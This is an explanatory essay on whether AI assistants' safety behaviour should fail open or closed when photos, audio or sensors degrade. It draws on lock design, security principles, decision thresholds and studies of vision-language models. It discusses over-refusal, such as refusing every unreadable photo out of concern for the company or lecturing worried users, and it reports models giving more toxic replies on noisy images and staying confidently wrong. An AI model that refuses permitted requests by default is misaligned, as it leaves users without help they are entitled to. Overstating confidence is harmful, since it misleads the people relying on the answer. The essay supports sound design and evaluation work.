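# Should safety behaviour fail open or closed when an input channel degrades?

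## What do failing open and failing closed mean for a system that sees and hears?

When a safety check lacks the information it needs, a system that fails open goes ahead with the action, while one that fails closed withholds it. Engineers have long used these terms for locks, valves and computer networks. The distinction now matters for AI assistants, cars and robots too, because they act on images, sound and sensor readings, which often go wrong in ordinary use.

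Suppose a user photographs a pill bottle and asks an assistant whether it is safe to take two tablets, but the label is blurred in the photo. The bottle's shape and a smear of red suggest an ordinary painkiller at a strength where two tablets are a normal adult dose, but it could be a stronger version of the same drug or something else.

The assistant could go with the most probable reading and reply that two are fine. This best-guess policy fails open. The assistant could instead fall back on a conservative default, a preset cautious response for any input too poor to judge, such as advice to take nothing until a pharmacist has looked at the bottle. This fails closed. Or it could say that it can't read the strength and ask for a closer, better-lit photo. This also withholds the answer, though perhaps only for ten seconds, and it is the only response of the three that might get the assistant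 better evidence. The best choice depends on how likely each reading is and how bad a wrong answer would be.

An input channel is a route by which a system receives information, such as a camera, typed text, microphone audio or a distance sensor. Degradation is any loss of information in a channel, from slight blur or noise, through low resolution and dropout, to complete failure. In the pill-bottle case, only the camera channel has degraded. The typed question arrived intact, so the assistant has a clear request but poor evidence, and the clear request can prompt a fluent answer despite the poor evidence.

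### Locks, and which harm you fear

iDigHardware's *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022) describes two kinds of electric lock. A fail safe lock needs power to stay locked, so a power cut releases it. A fail secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked during a power cut. Someone worried about fire wants the lock to release, but someone worried about burglars doesn't.

England's fire guidance prioritises escape. Under the UK government's *Approved Document B volume 2* (2019), electric locks on escape routes should unlock if the fire alarm operates, if the power or the system fails, or if somebody triggers the override. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012) points out that if every lock worked this way, every power failure would open the building to anyone outside.

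Most doors avoid the problem because the two fears concern opposite sides of the door. iDigHardware explains that on a typical access-controlled door, the lock controls only who comes in, and the inside handle lets people out whatever the lock is doing. Because the lock doesn't stop people leaving, fail secure locks are much more common. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* makes a similar point about a shop's emergency exit, which lets insiders leave in an emergency without letting outsiders in. Fire safety can also require a lock to fail secure. An electric strike (the powered catch in a door frame) must be fail secure on a fire door, since the door has to stay latched to act as a barrier.

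In August 2026 Tesla recalled about 2.98 million vehicles in China because a severe crash could knock out the electrical system and stop people from opening the doors quickly from inside or outside, according to ABC News' *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles in China over door handle safety risks* (2026). The cars have a mechanical backup, but Kovac (2026), in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*, describes an owner who couldn't find the manual release when his Model 3 caught fire after a head-on collision, and who climbed out through a rear window. Kovac also cites a Bloomberg investigation that identified at least 15 people who died in crashes where Tesla doors could not open. A fallback is of little use if people can't find it when they need it, and an assistant whose conservative default is "ask a pharmacist" has a similar problem at two in the morning, when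 the user may not be able to reach one.

### The 1975 principle

Computer security has mostly favoured failing closed, to keep intruders out. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles for protecting stored information. One is fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the text in *Principles*, a lecture file for a security course: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a system denies access by default and its rules specify when someone may get in, instead of allowing access by default and trying to specify whom to keep out.

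They had two reasons for denying access by default. The designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of its objects, and denying access to those is safer. Mistakes are also easier to notice under this default. A faulty rule for granting permission tends to shut out someone who should have got in, which people detect quickly, whereas a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let someone in, which nobody may ever notice in normal use.

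Both reasons carry over to the pill bottle fairly well. No designer has anticipated every object that a user might photograph badly. A user who gets no answer also knows it at once, while one who gets a confident answer about the wrong drug has no sign that anything is wrong. The underlying assumption that a refusal leaves everyone in "a safe situation" carries over less well. It mostly holds for a file on a shared computer, which will still be there tomorrow, but not for someone who needs a dose of medicine tonight.

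Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, is relevant to inputs that fail partway through a task. It requires a check on every access, and Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An assistant on a video call might classify a scene as harmless while the picture is sharp. If the picture then breaks up, the assistant still has that classification, but the evidence for it is increasingly out of date.

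The security field still prefers failing closed. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes "failing open" as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available states. MITRE attributes this to a wish to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs low. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally passes each message only to the machine it is meant for. When the switch's address table overflows, it may keep the network running by broadcasting all traffic to every machine, including an eavesdropper's.

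The term "fail-safe" can refer to opposite behaviours. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default keeps people out, while a locksmith's fail-safe lock lets them in. "Open" and "closed" describe only what happens, so whether it is safe can be argued separately.

### How pictures and sound get in

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. In the common design, software resizes the photograph and cuts it into small square patches, and a neural network called an image encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. Another small network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for pieces of text, so the photograph and the typed question form one long sequence. An audio language model takes in sound directly, in much the same way. Software slices the recording into windows a few hundredths of a second long and measures how strong each pitch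 is in each slice, and an encoder turns these measurements into input for the language model. (Some voice assistants convert speech to text first and pass on only the transcript, which loses tone of voice and most background noise.) A blurred photo yields as many patches as a sharp photo of the same size, and a minute of static yields as many slices as a minute of speech, so a ruined input takes up as much of the sequence as a good one. The format has no flag for "unreadable". Any sign of trouble has to come from the numbers, and whether the model responds to it depends on training.

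A safety filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four places to apply one, which are the user's input, a tool call (an action that an AI agent proposes to take through another program), the tool's response, and the final output. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* describes how the classifiers grade text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels from safe to high. The model itself is also trained to refuse some requests. A blurred photo can therefore mislead the filter, the model, or both, and one may become too permissive while the other becomes too strict.

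### Four different losses

"Degraded input" can cover at least four different losses, and a sensible response to one of them may be useless for another.

In the pill bottle example so far, the assistant is missing evidence about the world, specifically the fact that decides the answer. Nothing about the request is suspicious. The natural response is abstention, which means saying that the question can't be answered from the input given, without implying anything about the user.

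The same blurred photo could come with a different question, such as how to crush the tablets so that nobody will taste them in a drink. If the label is for a child's antibiotic, the user is a parent with an everyday problem, but if it is for a strong sedative, the user may be planning to drug someone. The blur now hides evidence about whether the request is harmful, so a system that guesses which drug it is also guesses what the user intends.

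The safety filter itself can also fail. A photo may be sharp while the classifier that should check it is offline, in which case asking the user for a better photo would not help. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a version from 2024, describes how Azure OpenAI, a service through which companies run OpenAI's models, handles this. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the system fails open: the request completes without filtering, and the response carries an error message that the customer's software can look for.

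Finally, a system can lose a sensor that it needs to finish an action already under way. For example, a kitchen robot's camera might cut out while the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. The problem is that the robot can't see where to put the pan, not that it has to answer a question or judge someone's intentions.

Confusing unclear input with unclear intent makes for bad products. An assistant that treats an illegible label as a hint of bad intent will lecture a worried person about drug misuse. It may also give a poisoner its best guess if it treats the question about the drink as only a reading problem.

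It also makes for bad measurement. Task accuracy is how often a system reads, describes or answers correctly, leaving aside whether it should have answered. The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests, harmful or harmless, that a model declines, and over-refusal is declining a harmless one. A refusal rate for harmful requests is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model given sharp photos refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, and that with blurred photos it refuses only 60 of the harmful ones. What happened depends on the harmless requests:

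| Photos | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | (starting point) |
| Blurred, case A | 60 of 100 | 1 of 100 | The model needs stronger signs of harm before it refuses |
| Blurred, case B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | The model has got worse at telling harmful from harmless |

In case A, the refusal threshold (how strong the signs of harm must be before a model refuses) has moved. Under the usual statistical model of such judgments, which assumes bell-shaped scores, the ability to separate the two groups is about the same as before. In case B, the threshold has not moved, but that ability is mostly gone. A developer can move a threshold back, but no setting will restore information that the blur removed.

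### When doing nothing is the permissive error

Failing closed can mean refusing a request, as with the pill bottle, where the risk lies in answering. It can also mean taking action when nobody has made a request. Suppose a voice assistant in somebody's kitchen picks up a thud and then a garbled shout, which might be "help me" or the television. If the assistant goes on playing the radio, it fails open, because it behaves as though all were well on evidence that doesn't support this. To fail closed, it would turn the radio down, ask whether the person is all right, and perhaps ring a relative if no reply comes.

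Designers of industrial alarms have long tended to wire the circuit so that current flows all the time and a broken wire sets off the alarm. If current flowed only during an alarm, a break would go undetected and would block real alarms.

In these definitions, the "action" that a safety check guards is whatever could do harm if the check wrongly lets it through. With the pill bottle, that action is giving the reassuring answer, and with the shout, it is carrying on as normal. A designer who only asks whether the assistant should respond or keep quiet will get one of these cases backwards. The assistant should not call an ambulance at every loud noise, because a household that gets paramedics at the door after every action film will unplug it and lose the check altogether. Asking aloud is much less disruptive, and a clear answer settles the matter.

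Failing closed also requires a safe way to stop. On many railways with mechanical signals, if the cable to a signal arm snaps, the arm falls under its own weight to "danger" and trains halt, which is usually safe. The robot with the pan has no safe way to stop. If it freezes, it holds hot oil in mid-air in a room with people in it. If it puts the pan down blind, it may miss the worktop, and if it carries on to the table, it is relying on an outdated image of the room. A car in the fast lane has a similar problem. When engineers can't find a safe way to stop, they tend to rely on redundancy, such as several engines with separate fuel supplies, so that the system can still finish the job after one failure.

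An assistant that only talks can face the same problem. Suppose it is guiding someone by video as they treat a badly bleeding arm, and the picture freezes. If it goes quiet, or says it can't give medical advice without a clear image, the person is left with a half-treated wound. But it still has audio, so it can tell the person that the picture has frozen, have them keep pressing on the wound, which is right whatever the camera would have shown, and ask them to describe what they see.

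## When should a system answer, refuse or ask for better input?

Under decision theory, the choice over the blurred pill bottle depends on whether the probability of harm exceeds a threshold set by how bad each kind of mistake would be. The pill-bottle figures below are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### From a photo to a decision

Suppose two tablets would be a harmful dose for 1 in 100 of the bottles people ask about. This is the prior probability of harm, before the assistant looks at the photo. As odds, it is 1 to 99.

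The photo then shifts the odds by a factor known as the likelihood ratio. This is how often a piece of evidence turns up with harmful bottles, divided by how often it turns up with harmless ones. Say that a dark band runs round the label on 80% of harmful bottles and 4% of harmless ones. A sharp photo of the band then has a likelihood ratio of 80/4, or 20. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers:

posterior odds of harm = prior odds × likelihood ratio

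The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which raises the probability from 1% to about 17%. A sharp photo of a label with no band has a likelihood ratio of 20/96, or about 0.21, which lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.2%.

Next come the costs. Let R be the cost of withholding an answer that would have done no harm, and H the cost of going ahead with one that does harm. If the probability of harm is p, answering costs p × H on average and withholding costs (1 − p) × R. Withholding is cheaper when p is above the threshold

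t = R / (R + H)

If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, then R = 1, H = 50 and the threshold t is 1/51, or about 2%. The assistant should therefore withhold an answer for the bottle with the band, where the probability of harm is 17%, and give one for the bottle without the band, where the probability is far below 2%.

### What blur does to the rule

In a blurred photo, the band is hard to tell from a shadow. A dark smear might be only 1.5 times as common with harmful bottles as with harmless ones. The odds that the bottle is harmful are then 1.5 to 99, a probability of about 1.5%. This is below the threshold, so the assistant answers. If the bottle does have the band, a sharp photo would have led the assistant to withhold. The assistant answers because it has less information, even though the bottle is no safer.

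Now suppose that a harmful answer is 200 times as bad as a needless refusal. The threshold drops to 1/201, or about 0.5%, and the assistant withholds its answer when it sees the same smear. This time, people with plain labels lose out, because they would have got an answer from a sharp photo.

As a channel degrades, its output depends less on the truth, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and the posterior probability moves back to the prior. When no information gets through, the system can only compare the prior with the threshold t. It then fails open on every request if the prior is below t, and closed on every request if the prior is above t, even if nobody chose either policy.

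Testing on sharp photos won't reveal which one a system has. Take 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and an assistant that follows the rule exactly:

| Cost of a harmful answer (H) | Photos | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sharp | 20 of 100 | 396 of 9,900 |
| 50 | No information | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 |
| 200 | Sharp | 20 of 100 | 396 of 9,900 |
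| 200 | No information | 0 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 |

The two versions make identical decisions while the camera works and opposite ones when it fails.

Blur also makes the decision depend much more on guesswork. When the band is clearly visible, withholding is right for any prior above about 0.1%, and for any H above about 5. When only the smear is visible, estimating the prior at 1.4% instead of 1%, or H at 70 instead of 50, would reverse the decision, and few developers could defend their estimates to that precision.

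### The option to ask

At a probability of 1.5%, answering has an expected loss of about 0.75 and withholding about 0.99. The assistant could instead ask for another photo. Asking adds a loss k, for the delay and the user's trouble, and produces a clear photo with probability q. Assume for now that a clear photo would prevent any mistake, perhaps because it shows the printed strength. If the retry fails, the assistant is back where it started, and answering is still the better option, with an expected loss of 0.75. The total expected loss from asking is therefore k + (1 − q) × 0.75, which is lower than the loss from answering now if k is less than 0.75 × q.

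If 80% of retries work (q = 0.8), asking is worthwhile as long as the loss from asking, k, is less than 60% of the loss from a needless refusal. Ten seconds with a phone camera is surely a smaller loss than that. A retry that revealed only whether the label has a band would be worth a bit less, because the band isn't a perfect guide. The expected loss after such a photo is about 0.16, so the limit on k falls to about 0.59 × q.

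Asking is best in a middle range of probabilities, which runs from 0.5% to 75% when k = 0.2 and q = 0.8. Below that range the assistant should just answer, and above it the assistant should just withhold. Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat, withhold treatment or test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks. The doctor should test only if the probability of disease falls between them.

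Asking fails when q is close to zero or k is very large. If the label has worn off, no photo of it will help. The sharp photo of the band, at 17%, is inside the range for asking, but a second picture of the same band would add nothing, so the assistant would have to ask for something else, such as the other side of the bottle. A camera in an empty building has no user to ask, and someone holding a bleeding wound has no time for a better photo. Each failed retry is also evidence that the next one will fail, so the assistant should lower its estimate of q each time and eventually stop asking. It then has to answer or withhold, so a system that asks still needs a default.

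Sometimes the assistant can leave the missing check to the user, by saying that two tablets are fine if the label gives the ordinary strength. The user then doesn't need to send a second photo, but does need to be able to read the label.

In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) used real conversations to estimate how many syllables asking a question adds. A voice system directed pedestrians through a virtual city and located them from what they said they could see. When it was unsure what it had heard, it could accept the phrase, discard it, ask about it, or repeat it in passing and carry on. Skantze counted syllables because the total number spoken was the best predictor of user satisfaction among 16 test users.

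A mailbox ruled out 78% of the places where the user might be, so the word was worth checking. By Skantze's formulas and averages, asking the user about it is expected to add the fewest syllables to the dialogue when the chance of having heard correctly is between about 11% and 76%. The "two" in "two storey building" ruled out only 12% of places, and asking about it is never the most efficient option, so the system should discard the word if it is less than about 71% sure and accept it otherwise. Mishearing the user's destination added about 262 syllables on average, so asking was worthwhile until the system was about 96% sure.

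These thresholds come from Skantze's cost estimates, not from a trial of a system that used them. In Skantze's data, when the system asked users to confirm something it had heard correctly, they failed to do so 33% of the time. Skantze suggests that the clipped questions had unnatural intonation and that many users didn't realise what they were for. When the system had misheard and repeated its mistake in passing, users failed to correct it 82% of the time. Users may also fail to correct an assistant that misreads a blurred label and mentions its reading halfway through an answer.

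Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that standard safety tests often score a clarifying question as a refusal. This can make asking look worse than it is, and a developer who trained a model to lower its refusal rate on these tests could end up training it not to ask.

### Rules for rejecting an input

C. K. Chow published the general form of the answer-or-withhold rule in 1970, for machines that sort patterns into classes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost-based model back to Chow. This model aims to minimise the expected loss from errors and rejections together. The best strategy is to find the most probable class and reject the input if that class's probability is below a cut-off. A best-guess policy is the same rule without the cut-off. If the loss from an error is 50 times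 the loss from a rejection, the cut-off is 1 − 1/50, or 98%. This differs very slightly from the pill-bottle threshold because Chow's model counts a loss for every rejection, including those that prevent a mistake.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Separate thresholds help if the errors follow a stable pattern, but a threshold tuned on one kind of blur may not work for another.

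Another difficulty is setting the penalty for a rejection. As *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) recounts, El-Yaniv and Wiener thought cost models unsuitable because this penalty is often so hard to quantify. Their alternative, selective classification, leaves costs out. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two quantities this approach uses. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which in the simplest case is the error rate. A system might get 8% of its answers wrong if it answers everything, but only 1% if it answers the 60% of inputs it is most confident about. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible confidence cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve.

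A developer can pick a point on the curve by fixing the risk and answering as many inputs as possible, or by fixing the coverage and making as few errors as possible. This choice also determines what happens when the input gets worse. If photos become blurred, a system that keeps its risk at 2% has to answer fewer of them, so it moves towards failing closed. A system that keeps its coverage at 60% has to accept more errors, so it moves towards failing open. A developer who sets either target without weighing the harm of errors against the harm of refusals is still making this choice, but can more easily overlook it.

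*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes the first approach. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the method finds a confidence cut-off for a trained network that meets it with high probability. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, the network answered almost 60% of the images, with a 99.9% probability guarantee that its top five guesses would miss the right label on at most 2% of those it answered. The guarantee is based on a sample of labelled images, so it covers new images only if they come from the same mix, and it no longer applies if a user's lens is greasy.

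Designers of voice systems faced the same trade-off long before assistants could process images. A speech recogniser gives each utterance a confidence score, and many systems reject anything below a preset threshold. If the threshold is too low, the system acts on things the user never said, and if it is too high, the user has to keep repeating things the system had recognised correctly. Designers used to rely mostly on rules of thumb, such as counting a misunderstanding as twice as bad as a rejection. The manual for one widely used recogniser set the threshold at 45 out of 100 and strongly advised against changing it. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, proposed estimating how bad each kind of error is from recorded conversations, and Bohus (2007) gives the full account in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational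 Spoken Language Interfaces*.

The data came from 449 conversations between 46 people and RoomLine, a voice system for booking conference rooms. Bohus fitted a statistical model that used the average number of details the system got right and wrong per turn to predict whether a booking succeeded. The model treated three situations separately. When RoomLine asked for a specific value, such as a start time, a wrong detail hurt the odds of success about 1.4 times as much as a right one helped. When it asked an open question or a yes/no question, wrong details mattered less than right ones.

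Bohus then simulated different thresholds and picked the best for each situation. RoomLine had been using 0.3 for all of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best threshold was 0.61 for specific values and zero for open and yes/no questions, which means RoomLine would never reject an answer to either. From old conversations, the model predicted that success would rise from 82.75% to 87.16%. Bohus notes that confirming this would take a new experiment, since different thresholds might change how people talk to the system. The estimated harm from wrong details after open and yes/no questions was also too imprecise to rule out zero.

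The zero for open questions came partly from a fault in the confidence scores. The model that produced them was trained on earlier callers, many of whom were testing the system's limits, so their long sentences were mostly requests RoomLine couldn't handle. The people in the study used long sentences for real bookings. One asked for a room for forty people with a network connection and a projector. RoomLine identified the size and equipment correctly but scored the sentence 0.14 and rejected it. After open questions, RoomLine wrongly rejected 17.4% of utterances, compared with about 2% elsewhere. A threshold set from outcomes can correct for this kind of mismatch, but only after somebody has collected outcomes under the new conditions.

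### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In this case, "yes" means refusing. The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The theory assumes that the model gives each request a score for how harmful it seems, that the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the model refuses when the score passes a fixed point. Two formulas then recover sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

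d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a distance along a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't distinguish the groups. The model leans towards refusing when c is negative and towards answering when c is positive. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes a textbook example in which a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85% give d′ = 2.00 and c = −0.50.

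The model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests when the photos are sharp has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. In case A, where blur changes the rates to 60% and 1%, d′ is 2.58 and c is 1.04. In case B, where blur changes them to 60% and 40%, d′ is 0.51 and c is still 0. The equal-width assumption may not hold, and as Stanislaw and Todorov explain, one pair of rates can't test it. Testing it requires graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

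*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the best criterion as ln(β)/d′, where β combines the prior odds with the payoffs. For the pill bottle, β is the odds that the request is harmless multiplied by R/H, so β = 99/50, or about 2. Because d′ is the denominator, the best criterion moves further from zero as sensitivity falls. When d′ drops from 2.56 to 0.51, the criterion rises from 0.27 to 1.35, and a model that follows it refuses 14% of harmful requests instead of 84%. With H = 200, the criterion falls from −0.27 to −1.39, and refusals of harmless requests rise from 16% to 87%. In both cases the threshold t on the probability of harm stays the same, but a request must look more alarming (in the first case) or less alarming (in the second) before its probability passes t.

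Real models may not adjust their criterion like this. It can also move for reasons unrelated to evidence. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which attaching an empty picture was enough to move it.

A developer can make a model fail closed more often by instructing it to do so. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models on text requests with different system prompts, which are standing instructions from the developer. Some told the model to refuse by default if it was unsure. The prompts mostly changed how willing the models were to refuse, with smaller and less consistent effects on how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that put refusing first than under prompts that put answering first. The evidence on the newest models is thin, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude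 Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar result for juries, where the definition of reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

The rule also requires a system to weigh how much is at stake. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate with reasoning switched off, 18 answered yes less often than they should have. The models responded to whether a tool would do harm, but none approved a very helpful tool reliably more often than a slightly helpful one. The typical model approved only about half of the helpful actions, so its approval rate could have risen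 with the size of the benefit. A perfect model would also show no difference, but only because it would approve every helpful action. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Where the numbers come from

The rule needs a probability of harm, and the model's own confidence can be a badly wrong estimate of it when the input is degraded. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), severely darkening photos of food cut one small model's accuracy from 99% to 22%, while its average stated confidence stayed at 87%. If an error is treated as five times as bad as a rejection, Chow's rule rejects any input with more than a 20% chance of error. A system that relied on the model's stated confidence would put that chance at 13% on average and usually answer, although the real figure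 was 78%. The rule would fail open because the confidence estimate was wrong, even if that weighting was well chosen.

The prior is also uncertain, and it may differ between blurred and sharp photos. People with shaky hands or poor eyesight probably take more blurred photos, and they may also be older and on several medicines, which makes an extra dose riskier. If so, the blur is itself evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Even weak evidence would be enough, because raising the prior from 1% to 1.4% changes the decision about the smeared label.

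The calculation also assumes that withholding prevents the harm, but some people will take the two tablets whatever the assistant does. If half of them would, withholding prevents only half the harm, so H should be 25 instead of 50, and the threshold rises from about 2% to about 4%. A refusal that explains the danger might stop more of them than one that doesn't, which would be a reason to withhold more often.

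Finally, the harm from a needless refusal (R) falls mostly on the user. The harm from a bad answer (H) also falls on the user, or whoever swallows the tablets, but such an answer can also bring the company a lawsuit and bad publicity. Suppose the company counts the full H of 50 but only a tenth of the user's R. The threshold falls from about 2% to about 0.2%, which is below the 1% prior, so the assistant refuses every photo it can't read. A user in pain at night, with no pharmacist to call, might put R at 5, which raises the threshold to about 9%, so the assistant answers.

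## Do models stop refusing before they stop reading a damaged image?

The pill-bottle calculation included only one effect of blur, the loss of evidence about the label. But damage to an image could separately affect a vision-language model's ability to read it and its ability to refuse a harmful request. If reading fails first, the model can't follow a harmful request in a badly blurred image because it can't read it. If refusal fails first, there is a range of damage over which the model can still read a harmful request but no longer refuses it. A developer who checks only whether the model can still read would miss that range.

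### What damage does to accuracy

How damaged an image looks to a person poorly predicts how badly a model will do with it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on images altered in 133 ways, including fog, compression, rotation and covered patches. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday perception, strong darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Mild glass blur, which jumbles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, looks much less serious but lowered their scores by 8.1 points. The worst alteration lowered one model's score by 34 points. Flipping the image top to bottom loses no information, but it did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded kinds of damage at their strongest.

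Depending on the model, about two thirds to nine tenths of the mild alterations lowered performance by at most one point. A product that falls back on a conservative default whenever a photo looks too dark would therefore block many photos the model could have handled, and it would miss photos damaged by glass blur.

Saxena and colleagues also tested the nine models without images. The models, which score 85% to 91% on sharp images, still answered 38% to 45% of the MMBench questions correctly from the wording alone. On MMMU-Pro, a test with university-level questions, removing the image lowered scores by only 7 to 17 points. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the image contributed anything, and a user whose camera has failed may keep getting plausible replies for some time.

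The effect of image damage depends on the type of question as well as the type of damage. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* that motion blur cut the score of Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model, from 45.2 to 32.5 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures. Nearly all of the loss came from questions that depend on fine print. The score on charts and other figures fell from 57.6 to 27.9, while the score on geometry problems rose slightly, from 41.8 to 43.8.

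Phi-3-Vision apparently scored 45.2 on maths questions with both sharp and foggy images, but all twelve sub-scores also match to the decimal, so the fog results may be a copying error. The evidence from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Alibaba model, is firmer. It scored 61.6 on sharp images, 56.6 with motion blur and 61.6 again with fog. Its score on a separate test of reading text in photos dropped from 77.9 to 73.7 in fog, so the fog had clearly been added but didn't affect its maths score.

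The "paradox" in the title is that damaging images sometimes raises a model's score. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, gained about one point on MathVista when Xing and colleagues damaged the images. They suggest that the damage made the model concentrate on the relevant parts. A one-point gain is weak evidence for this when the model gets fewer than a quarter of the questions right.

The results for repaired images matter more to a product designer. Running motion-blurred images through a restoration program raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's text-reading score from 61.4 to 70.3, but lowered its maths score from 56.6 to 48.6. An assistant that automatically sharpens every poor photo could get better at reading labels and worse at something else, and the user would have no sign of which had happened.

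### Noise and toxic language

None of these scores measures whether a model should have answered. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, measured both helpfulness and safety on the same three open models, with and without mild Gaussian noise (random speckle across the whole image). To test safety, they gave each model an image and 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out offensive language, and counted the replies an automatic classifier rated toxic. Toxicity is related to refusal but isn't the same thing.

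Noise made all three models less helpful and more toxic. Wang and colleagues then retrained them on Robust-VLGuard, a set of 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary tasks, adding noise at random to most of the training images. The retraining took about three hours on one graphics processor.

| Model | Version | Helpfulness score, clean image | Helpfulness score, noisy image | Toxic replies, clean image | Toxic replies, noisy image |
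|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | Original | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | Retrained | 56.2 | 52.5 | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Original | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Retrained | 30.3 | 29.8 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | Original | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | Retrained | 26.9 | 27.3 | 16.0% | 16.5% |

Retraining made every model much less toxic, and for two of the three it also removed nearly all the effect of noise. It lowered the helpfulness of InternVL2 and LLaVA on clean images by about three points. The figures don't show whether refusal or image reading fails first, because the two scores have different scales and the test used one main level of noise. LLaVA's 2.4-point rise in toxic replies is also small enough to treat with caution.

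InternVL2 trained on VLGuard, an older safety set, gave toxic replies 27.7% of the time with clean images, slightly less often than the version trained on Robust-VLGuard. With noisy images, its rate rose to 39.9%, against 34.5% for the Robust-VLGuard version. A developer who compared their toxicity only on clean images would have picked the one that does worse on noisy images. The two training sets differ in content as well as in noise, so the noise may not explain the whole gap.

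Wang and colleagues saw a change in the same direction in four newer models that had not been retrained. At the heaviest of three noise levels, toxic replies rose by 3 points for Llama 3.2 Vision and by 9 to 12 points for the other three, which included Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Safety training could also affect how well a model reads a poor image. *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?* (Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues, from a 2026 workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR) compared four base models with versions given alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The paper divided each aligned model's error rate on damaged images by its base model's, so a ratio below 1 means the aligned version had the lower error rate. The ratios were 0.64, 0.90, 1.10 and 1.19.

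These apparently mixed results support almost no conclusion. The ratio doesn't account for how well the models do on sharp images. The aligned model in the 0.64 pair already got 80% of the questions right on one sharp-image test, against 30% for its base version, so much of its advantage was unrelated to damage. Mireku and colleagues warn that some of the base models could barely follow the task format and that each test used only 10 to 50 questions. In one comparison, the base model's accuracy rose from 20% to 50% as the blur got heavier, and small samples tend to produce results like this. The study also measured only accuracy, so it provides no evidence about refusals.

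### When an image changes but its meaning doesn't

If refusals depended only on an image's content, a speckled background or a slight tilt shouldn't affect them as long as the text stays readable. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested this by asking 18 models to describe images of written instructions, some harmful and some harmless, and then altering the images in five ways that kept the meaning: a photographic background, a noisy background, rotation, smaller type and translation into another language.

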